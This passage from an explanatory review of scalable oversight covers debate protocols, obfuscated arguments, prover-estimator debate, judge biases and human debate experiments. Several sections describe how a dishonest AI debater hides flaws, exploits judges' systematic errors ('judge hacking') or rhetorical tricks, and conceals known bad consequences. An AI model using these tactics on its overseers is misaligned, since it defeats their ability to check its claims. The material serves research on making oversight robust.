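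Testing helped when people chose the right test. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. That test is a counterexample to the claim that the program always gives the right balance. Across all the tasks, finding a revealing case was harder than recognising what it meant: participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of 71 cases, and recognised the problem in 30 of those 35.

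Tests can also give false reassurance. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct. But a passed test shows only that the code worked in the case tested, and tests can miss the same cases the reviewer failed to imagine.

People who watch a plan run can catch mistakes that nobody could find by reading it. When He and colleagues let people correct the assistant at each step, the success rate for the trip to Japan rose from about 5% to more than 20%. This was safe because the bookings were simulated. Checking a real plan this way safely requires a realistic simulation or a way to undo the agent's actions.

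To learn from experience, reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the researchers told them. Someone who approves the warehouse robot's plan may wait a long time for such feedback. If the robot chooses its routes at random, about 999 runs in 1,000 will go well, and each will seem to confirm that the approval was right. An organisation could give its reviewers better feedback by mixing plans with known flaws into their work and telling them which ones they missed. But reviewers would then practise finding only flaws that somebody had already thought of.

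## How do debate and decomposition break a universal claim into cases a person can judge?

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were much better at recognising evidence of a hidden defect than at finding it. If reviewers of AI plans are similar, they mainly need help finding counterexamples. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, gives that job to an AI. In the simplest form of debate, a person judges one case instead of a claim about every case.

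### One claim, one challenge, one verdict

In debate, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each AI for winning, and one wins only if the other loses.

Suppose Alice claims that, under a given plan, a warehouse robot never enters the loading bay. Bob names a route, and the judge checks only that route. If the plan allows the route and the route enters the bay, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true, because Bob would name a counterexample if one existed.

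The judge's single verdict carries a lot of weight if a capable opponent chose the route as the worst one available. A favourable route that a reviewer happens to imagine is almost worthless as evidence. If Bob finds a counterexample 90% of the time when one exists, and the judge recognises it 90% of the time, they catch 81% of false claims, whereas the reviewer who picked five routes at random had a 0.5% chance of finding a counterexample.

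Some cases are too long for a person to follow. If Alice and Bob disagree about where a robot ends up after a million steps, Alice can state where it is halfway through, and Bob can say which half of her account is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

### From "for every" to "there exists" and back

More complicated claims alternate between "there exists" and "for every". Alice makes the choices that follow "there exists", because she needs only one example that works. Bob makes the choices that follow "for every", because he needs only one counterexample.

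| Who chooses | Form of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge can check it directly | This route enters the bay |
| Alice | There exists an x | Some route enters the bay |
| Alice, then Bob | There exists an x such that for every y | Some plan keeps the robot out of the bay on every route |
| Alice, Bob, then Alice | There exists an x such that for every y there exists a z | Some plan leaves the robot a safe detour, whichever aisle is blocked |

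Without an opponent, an AI can prove claims of the second kind to a judge by producing the route, but it cannot prove "no route enters the bay" this way because no single route shows that. Adding Bob as an opponent lets the judge check "for every" claims too.

Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time judge, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. They prove that, with this judge, perfect play in a debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves, and checking every one of an exponentially large number of cases.

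The proof relies on an earlier theorem that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of "there exists" and "for every" steps that ends in something easy to check. Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for these steps, and the judge checks only the end of the chain. Similarly, a beginner who can't find the best move in a game of Go can watch two experts play and see who wins.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because the results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In their one experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a third program judged the debate after seeing only six pixels. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when the debaters chose them.

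### Confirming the parts instead

A reviewer could also divide the plan into parts and check each one. In amplification, the best-known scheme of this kind, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers.

Small errors add up when there are many parts. If a plan has 1,000 parts and each verdict has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of the verdicts are right is

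0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To raise that to 95%, the reviewer could afford only about one error in 20,000 verdicts.

The consequences depend on the kind of error. If all 1,000 parts are safe, every error is a false alarm, and the reviewer rejects the safe plan 63% of the time. A reviewer with an affirmation bias tends to miss unsafe parts instead. One who never rejects a safe part but misses 40% of unsafe ones will pass a plan with one unsafe part 40% of the time, however many parts the plan has. Errors may also be correlated, because a reviewer who misunderstands one rule can misjudge every part it applies to.

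Even if a reviewer judges every part of a plan correctly, the whole plan may still be unsafe. Suppose a platform can hold 1,000 kg, and two robots each leave a 600 kg load on it. Each delivery is safe by itself, but together they overload the platform. The reviewer could also check pairs of parts, but a plan with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and some dangers arise only when three parts coincide. In a debate about the whole plan, Bob can name a case in which both loads are on the platform.

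Debates can go wrong in a similar way if the rules let Bob challenge only one of Alice's statements at a time. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe debates between people in which a dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. They changed the rules so that the opponent could also challenge whether the claims supported the conclusion. In the platform example, Bob would challenge the step from "each delivery is safe" to "the plan is safe".

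Bob can also mislead the judge by combining events that are each plausible but would almost never happen together. Even a case that will almost certainly never happen refutes a strictly universal claim. But an engineer may only want to know that the risk is below one in a million, and a single case cannot show whether it is. Irving and colleagues recognised a version of this problem for simulations that involve chance, but left it unsolved.

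### What Bob and the judge have to be able to do

Irving and colleagues base debate on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For a universal safety claim, this hypothesis holds only if Bob can find a counterexample when one exists and the judge can recognise it.

Bob is likely to fail if Alice is much more capable, because she may know of dangers that he cannot see. In a discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving wrote that Bob has to know what Alice knows. The usual solution is to have the same AI model play both roles, but two copies of one model probably share its blind spots. If neither copy has thought of the maintenance routine that sends patient records to an outside server, Alice will honestly call the plan safe and Bob will not object.

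Debate is therefore better at exposing dangers that an AI knows about than at discovering ones it has missed. Barnes and Christiano accept this limit because they are mainly concerned with a model that knows its plan will have bad consequences and doesn't say so. When Alice wins, the judge learns that Bob could not produce a counterexample, but one may still exist.

The judge's task is easier than imagining cases, but the judge can still make mistakes. Some of Hurley and colleagues' volunteers supported the answer "invalid" with a losing route that the specification did not allow. Bob could win with a false counterexample like that unless Alice points out the rule that the route breaks and the judge understands her explanation. Predictable mistakes are a more serious problem, because Alice and Bob can learn to exploit them.

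### A flaw that neither side can find

The PSPACE result assumes that Bob can find a flaw in Alice's argument if there is one. When people debated physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses a number with hundreds of digits. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them can take impractically long. Alice falsely claims that the number has no such factors, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some value X and none above it. Both she and her opponent, Bob, know that at least one of these two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he guesses, Alice splits that range in two and he faces the same choice again. Alice's claims that no number in a range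 is a factor have the same form as a safety claim, and the factor Bob needs is a counterexample.

The same trick works for a plan. Suppose that Alice and Bob have seen thousands of similar plans and both expect this robot to enter the bay on some route, though neither knows which. Alice claims that it never does, and gives two reasons:

1. No pallet ever blocks aisle 3.
2. If no pallet ever blocks aisle 3, the robot never enters the bay.

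If her overall claim is false, exactly one of these reasons is false: the first if a pallet sometimes blocks the aisle, the second if none ever does. As long as Bob doesn't know whether pallets ever block the aisle, he can't tell which reason to attack. Alice can then split each reason in the same way, using another fact that neither of them knows. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

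The judge can't simply reject every argument like this, because honest arguments can look the same. Suppose that the robot does stay out of the bay, and that Alice's honest argument has 1,024 steps that must all be true. Bob can dishonestly claim that the argument contains a mistake he can't locate. In both debates, the judge hears a long argument and a vague objection, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

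One solution, described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is for Alice to write out every step of a computation. Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that protocols like this let an honest debater win with polynomial computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. For the robot, Alice would list all 59,049 routes, Bob would check them, and a person would look at one. But with more moves, the list would soon be too long to write out. If Alice shortens it by making claims about groups of routes, Bob may again be unable to tell which claim is false.

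### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
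3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the main claim. If Bob's first estimate was off in the direction Alice named, she gains points and he loses them. If it was off in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and it becomes the main claim of the next round.
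6. In the last round, the judge rules on one small claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

The stakes rise every round, so that if Bob has been lying, Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and hides the flaw so well that neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and says that exactly one is false, which is consistent with the main claim being false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate of the chance that it is true will be only 10 percentage points too low. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, his error shrinks to about 1 point. She can gain only by knowing where his estimates are wrong, and she doesn't know that.

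But a dishonest Bob could give the same answers when all ten subclaims are true, and an honest Alice would gain just as little. She needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend so heavily on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong, even under the most damaging combination of errors.

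For example, suppose Alice concludes that most studies of a drug found it effective, because she counts two thirds of them as favourable. Her conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on n subclaims all being true, ρ is n. Each subclaim could be wrong only one time in n, but if exactly one is wrong each time, the conclusion is always wrong.

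If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, she can win by being honest. Otherwise, the protocol errs toward rejecting her claim. That is the right way to err when a plan might be dangerous, but it also means rejecting some plans that both debaters know are safe.

The proof also doesn't guarantee the right answer about any particular plan, only that training would lead Alice to answer correctly on almost all questions. It requires the number of subclaims per round to stay small, because each extra subclaim multiplies one factor in Bob's workload by eight. Three researchers who later joined the project found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

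Barnes was impressed by the technical work but wrote below Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that she did not think it solved her original examples. The method still cannot handle arguments in which every step must be correct, and a list of cases that must all be safe is such an argument.

### How easily one mistake can overturn a claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks how sensitive her argument is to mistakes, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge rules on a single small claim.

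Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's original claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another false claim, so a debate with d rounds catches her with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion verdicts. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, so it is more useful to someone who has to approve a particular plan.

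For the warehouse robot, though, the formula shows no reduction in checking. Alice could divide the routes by the robot's first move, then by its second, and so on for ten rounds. Each claim would depend on three subclaims that must all be true, so ρ is 3. The guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is therefore 1/3¹⁰, or one in 59,049. With 59 unsafe routes, the actual chance is 59 in 59,049, the same as when checking one route picked at random.

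The claim that the plan is unsafe is much easier to debate, because Alice can name one unsafe route, and ρ is then 1. Debate alone does not remove this imbalance between refuting a universal claim and proving it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about the subclaims only by asking the judge, because the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. If Bob has a good sense of where plans go wrong, he might still find the unsafe route quickly, but the theory cannot guarantee this.

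Alice may also be able to skip the routes and argue that the gate to the bay is always locked while the robot is running, and that the robot cannot get through a locked gate. Her conclusion then depends on two subclaims instead of 59,049. The first is still universal, but the judge has to think about locks and keys instead of every turn the robot might take. How well debate works for a safe plan therefore depends partly on whether someone designed the plan to be easy to argue for.

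### Learning to debate

All of these results describe what good debaters could do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that training may fail to produce such debaters even when a winning strategy exists. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards at first and have to infer them from the verdicts.

One difficulty is how to score Bob, who loses whatever he says if a plan is safe. If his training aims to minimise his worst-case losses, a useless reply scores as well as a clever one, because in the worst case every plan is safe and he loses every time. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, a Bob who is optimal in this sense never challenges Alice effectively, and she has a one in four chance of starting with a wrong answer and giving it forever.

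Counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided solves the problem in that example. Alice then gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, no matter how long training lasts. But for real plans, this would require knowing which plans have a counterexample for Bob to find, which is what the debate was supposed to reveal. Developers could plant flaws in the training plans, but Bob might then learn to find only flaws of that kind, as might a human reviewer trained this way.

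Competition may not be the best way to learn either. In another example, opposed debaters give wrong answers in half of the rounds in the worst case, even with the better scoring, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring cooperative training. For safety claims, cooperative training would lose some of the protection of an opponent trying to find the counterexample.

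## What happens to these schemes when the judge errs in a predictable way?

The theory of debate mostly assumes that the judge's final verdict is right, or wrong only at random. Real judges also make systematic errors, which repeatedly go in the same direction. AISI treats systematic human error as a separate research problem, and lists prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning among its causes. Accepting a universal claim after seeing a few favourable cases would be an error of this kind.

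### Why more judges may not help

If each of 25 judges gives a wrong verdict 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among them will be wrong less than 2% of the time. If all 25 instead misjudge the same 30% of questions, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, even though each judge is as accurate as before. Adding more judges who make the same errors won't lower that rate.

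Debate can make this worse, because the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose Alice can choose among 200 ways of arguing for a false claim, each ending in a different question. Even if the judge is wrong about only 1% of questions, with errors scattered at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will fool the judge. If training rewards Alice for winning, she will come to favour whatever has won before, even without understanding the judge's psychology. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge hacking. A dishonest Bob can do the same with true claims that the judge wrongly rejects.

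Repeating the debate doesn't solve the problem either. With the protocol from Li and colleagues, about 3,000 debates gave a 95% chance of catching a false claim in the earlier example. That calculation assumes that the judge recognises a false subclaim when the debate reaches one. If Alice has arranged her argument so that every trail of false claims ends in a subclaim the judge always accepts, all 3,000 debates will fail to catch the original false claim.

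### A judge who believes "always" too easily

The simplest form of debate protects a judge with an affirmation bias fairly well. Bob names one route, and the judge decides only whether that route enters the loading bay. But most plans need a longer argument, and its parts are often universal claims themselves. Alice might argue that the robot never enters the bay because the gate is always locked while the robot is running. She describes an ordinary Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday when the gate is locked, and the judge accepts the claim, even though cleaners open the gate on Sundays.

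Bob can counter the bias by mentioning Sunday, which gives the judge a single case to check. The bias therefore matters most when Bob doesn't know about the cleaners, or when the debate ends before he can reply. Alice can also exploit the bias, because she decides how to divide her argument. If she knows that part of it must be false, her best option is to put the falsehood in a general statement that sounds normal and has many favourable cases.

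Voting could even make an affirmation bias worse, because it amplifies whichever verdict is more common. The volunteers in the capture-the-flag study were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the robot to lose. If 25 judges each have a 40% chance of being right about such a specification, a majority vote will be right only about 15% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

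Universal claims allow a better rule, because one judge who finds a counterexample can show it to the others. If judges are right only when they have found a counterexample, and they search independently, at least one of the 25 will almost certainly find one. But if they all consider only ordinary weekdays, they will all miss a counterexample that occurs on a Sunday.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

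One response is to give Bob a limited power to overrule the judge. Researchers at the institute set out a rule of this kind in 2025. It treats the judge as an oracle, H, which takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

In principle, a long procedure could settle Alice's claim by putting a great many questions to H. Nobody can afford to run it in full, so a debate between Alice and Bob skips most of the steps. The procedure may be safe if H makes no errors, or only random ones, but unsafe with the systematic errors that people actually make. The new rule deals with those errors as follows:

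1. Assume that H is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which says how common each question is. Nobody has to know which questions these are.
2. Bob chooses which questions to mark for rejection. The marked questions can make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. When the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob replaces the answer with any answer he likes.
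4. The judge's other answers stand, and the debate continues as usual.

If Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, but if her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with false ones. Alice therefore needs an argument that holds up no matter which questions he marks. If the debaters have unlimited ability, she can win if and only if such an argument exists. The outcome is less clear when the debaters have limited computing power.

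For example, suppose that μ covers 1,000 equally common questions about the warehouse and that ε is 0.2%, so Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice says that three safeguards ensure the robot never enters the bay, and that any one of them would be enough by itself. The gate is always locked, a floor sensor always cuts the robot's power at the entrance, and a step at the entrance is always too high for its wheels. The judge answers one question about each safeguard.

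| Are the safeguards real? | What the judge believes | What Bob does | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is | The first two are real | Corrects both answers | Bob, rightly |
| All three are | All three are real | Falsely rejects two | Alice, rightly |
| Only the first two are | The first two are real | Falsely rejects both | Bob, wrongly |
| None is | All three are real | Corrects two answers | Alice, wrongly |

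In the first row, Alice would have won without the new rule. The third row shows the drawback of that protection, since the plan is safe but doesn't have enough safeguards to prove it. In the last row, the judge is wrong about three questions out of 1,000, so the assumption about ε is false and the protection fails.

An affirmation bias makes the case in the last row more likely, because all three questions ask whether something always holds. Raising ε to allow for the bias would require many safeguards. If the judge were wrong about 25 of the 1,000 questions, Alice would need 26 independent safeguards. But the rule is for errors in unknown places, and the designers of a debate can deal with a known bias in other ways, such as not letting the judge accept any "always" claim until Bob has had a chance to name an exception.

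The rule works very badly for an argument that goes through the cases one by one. If Alice lists all 59,049 routes and says each is safe, Bob can make her lose by overwriting the answer about just one of them, even if every route is safe and the judge is right about all of them. Prover-estimator debate had a similar problem with arguments in which every step must be correct.

### Which questions, and how many errors?

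The rule depends on how common each question is, which can be measured among the questions people normally answer or among those trained debaters put to the judge. These two distributions can differ enormously. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of ordinary questions about warehouses, but debates keep arriving at strange questions about what happens when two alarms sound during a software update. Such questions could make up almost none of the first distribution and most of the second, and the judge could get nearly all of them wrong.

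The choice of distribution also affects how much power Bob has. If μ covers a million ordinary questions and ε is still 0.2%, he can overwrite 2,000 answers. These may include every answer that matters to this robot, in which case Alice can never win. Defining μ over the questions that arise in debates avoids this problem but makes the assumption about the judge harder to believe, because the debaters have been looking for the judge's mistakes.

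The researchers' partial answer is that developers can at least observe which questions arise in debates by watching trained debaters, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions at all. But this doesn't show how often the judge answers correctly, so the limit on errors remains an assumption. Developers would also have to check again after further training, since the debaters may have learned to ask different questions.

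Measuring ε is difficult because debate is most useful for questions whose answers nobody knows, so there is no answer key to check the judge against. Researchers could give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often the judge disagrees with them. This would reveal mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but it would miss any that the experts share. Shared mistakes are a concern here because people recruited through a specialist symposium also misread temporal formulas.

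Another reply is to set ε by what is practical. Developers could raise it until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This would give as much protection as useful work allows, but that isn't guaranteed to be enough. The researchers concede that this option isn't ideal.

Bob also has to choose which questions to mark, but the full list of possible questions would be far too long to write down. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether to reject it, then reset him so that he can't change his policy as the debate goes on. They also ask him about questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to work out a good policy before seeing where Alice's argument leads, and nobody has yet found a way to let him develop it gradually.

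### Two ways for a check to fail

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, take a different approach to an unreliable judge. One AI makes a claim, and a person tests it with a series of small checks. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after a single failure. The theory separates two things that can go wrong:

- The check may be too weak to expose a false claim. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly.
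- The person may perform the check incorrectly. Let c be the lowest probability that they perform it correctly.

A check is certain to expose a false claim only if it is capable of doing so and the person performs it properly. The probability that a false claim passes is therefore at most

1 − c(1 − q).

If a check would catch a false claim half the time, and the person performs it correctly 90% of the time, a false claim has a 0.55 chance of passing. Requiring six passed checks reduces that chance to 0.55⁶, or about 3%, however the AI adapts its answers. But a true claim must also pass all six. Even if the AI always answers well, the theory guarantees only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of accepting a true claim, because it assumes that any check performed incorrectly could lead to a rejection.

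The calculation for false claims requires the 90% figure to hold at every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose instead that 10% of reviewers misunderstand the rule they are checking and pass everything, while the other 90% make no mistakes. Reviewers still perform 90% of checks correctly on average, but the chance of accepting a false claim after n checks is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ.

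| Checks passed | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| 12 | 0.08% | 10.0% |

With shared errors, the chance that a false claim passes every check never falls below 10%. After a false claim has passed six checks, there is an 88% chance that the reviewer misunderstands the rule, and so only a 12% chance that they will perform the seventh check correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is no evidence for the limit they need. The limit also has to hold when the AI gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

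The main example is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and checks requirements drawn at random. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates only one, each draw has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organiser performs each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one down to 5%. For the warehouse robot, even a perfect reviewer would need about 177,000 random draws to bring the risk of missing a single unsafe route down to 5%. That is three times the number of routes, because random draws often repeat.

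The method does better when each check has a good chance of exposing any error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication correctly would expose any mistake, but the work is tiring, and they assume a person would get it right 94% of the time. Five small random tests, each easier to do, lower the maximum risk of accepting a wrong result from about 6% to 3%. Few safety claims have tests like these, and Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees may not be available for claims about how a program behaves on every input.

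They have not tested the scheme on people, but they reported simulations in which one AI model questioned another without the prescribed checks. On one set of very hard exam questions, the questioning model accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was right.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a judge always reaches the right verdict, a debater can choose among accurate statements to shape what the judge learns about other matters.

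### Debates with human judges

Experiments have begun to show how debate affects people's mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning AI advisers. In 448 sessions, two AIs argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which had a 50% chance of being right. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy.

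Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The judges then chose between two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. In one experiment, the second choice was about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered.

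| Study and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Debate helped in both studies, but consultancy did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate also made judges with mainstream views less likely to abandon a correct answer, which they did in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Among sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small and could have been due to chance.

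The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is large, but much of it came from correcting beliefs that had made the judges worse than a coin toss, and they ended only about eight points above chance. On related questions, judges' scores were not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because the final scores in the two debate experiments were similar, but scores on the related questions could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the questions debated.

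Their results for groups fit the earlier calculations about shared errors. Combining the verdicts of several human judges, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of copies of one AI model gained little from voting, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. The researchers had given most of the judges in these panels the same belief, and when it was false, a majority vote usually preserved the error. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58% to 64%, but did not help panels of identical ones.

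### Debaters who play on the judge's weaknesses

In those experiments, nobody had told the debaters to exploit particular biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate exploitation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models argue about who committed the crime in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: repeating early information to anchor the judge, including logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon or simply making the speeches longer. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

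Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval about 3 to 14 points). The study was too small to show an effect for any single trick. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to rule for that side. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

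The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of a random attempt at manipulation, because Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge. But a debater in training would also keep the tricks that work, and could try far more than four. Liu and colleagues did not test whether training leads debaters to discover such tricks.

The mistake most like accepting a universal claim too easily appeared in a study without debates. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the answers were usually right. They rated their confidence, read the answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and rated their confidence again.

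Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that no information disputed the AI's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct. Like the Princeton students who called an inference valid after failing to find a counterexample, these participants gave too much weight to an unsuccessful search, and they were searching in fields they didn't know.

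Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference overall. Both groups were right about 73% or 74% of the time, while accepting every answer without research would have scored 75%. When the answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

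### What the experiments leave out

All of these experiments used factual questions with two possible answers. None asked people to judge whether a plan would always respect a constraint, so they can't show whether debate reduces the affirmation bias. They also measured how well judges did on a fixed set of debates. Carro and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence about the worst case, in which a debater can search for the claims a judge is most likely to get wrong.

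In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment, limited attention and limited counterfactual reasoning. Checking a safety claim depends on counterfactual reasoning, because the reviewer has to imagine events that the plan allows but that may never happen.

In its research agenda, AISI calls for more experiments with people, including tests of prover-estimator debate, which nobody had tried with human participants when the agenda was published. AISI also asks whether small changes to a debate can produce large changes in the verdict, and how to keep reviewers alert when almost everything they see is harmless. An experiment on universal claims could combine these aims. Two groups would judge debates about the same unsafe plans, and the debaters would earn money for winning. In one group, every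 debate would have to end with a claim about a single route. In the other, it could end with a universal claim such as "the gate is always locked". If the second group approved many more of the plans, designers would know to keep universal claims away from the judge.

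## Do instructions, training or extra effort make people better at finding counterexamples?

Even if debate designers avoid asking judges to assess universal claims, many reviewers will still have to decide whether a plan is always safe. Psychologists have tried to improve this kind of judgment with warnings, lessons, rewards and exercises in imagining failure. Several of these methods make people more doubtful without necessarily helping them find more flaws.

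### Stricter reviewers and better ones

Crane (2015), in *Debiasing Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis, uses signal detection theory to separate the two effects. For plan reviews, a hit can mean rejecting an unsafe plan and a false alarm can mean rejecting a safe one. (Studies of reasoning usually count acceptances instead, but the result is the same.) The standard measure of how well someone tells safe plans from unsafe ones is

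d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects safe and unsafe plans equally often has a d′ of zero.

The reviewer in an earlier example rejected 40% of unsafe plans and 10% of safe ones. Suppose a manager tells this reviewer to be more suspicious, and the false alarm rate rises to 30%. If only the reviewer's threshold has changed, d′ stays the same and the hit rate rises to 69%. A good training course might achieve the same hit rate without any extra false alarms. With 100 plans, 10 of them unsafe, the results would be roughly these:

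| Reviewer | Unsafe plans rejected (of 10) | Safe plans rejected (of 90) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 9 | 1.0 |
| More suspicious | 7 | 27 | 1.0 |
| Better trained | 7 | 9 | 1.8 |

The suspicious reviewer catches three more unsafe plans but rejects 18 more safe ones. Rejecting six more safe plans for each additional unsafe one caught may be worthwhile if an accident would be terrible. If only one plan in 100 were unsafe, the ratio would be nearly 70 to one.

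In an experiment, suspicion can easily be mistaken for skill. If half of the plans were unsafe, becoming more suspicious would raise the reviewer's accuracy from 65% to 70%, even though the reviewer would be no better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. With the mix of plans in the table, the same change would lower accuracy from 85% to 70%.

### Explaining what "must" means

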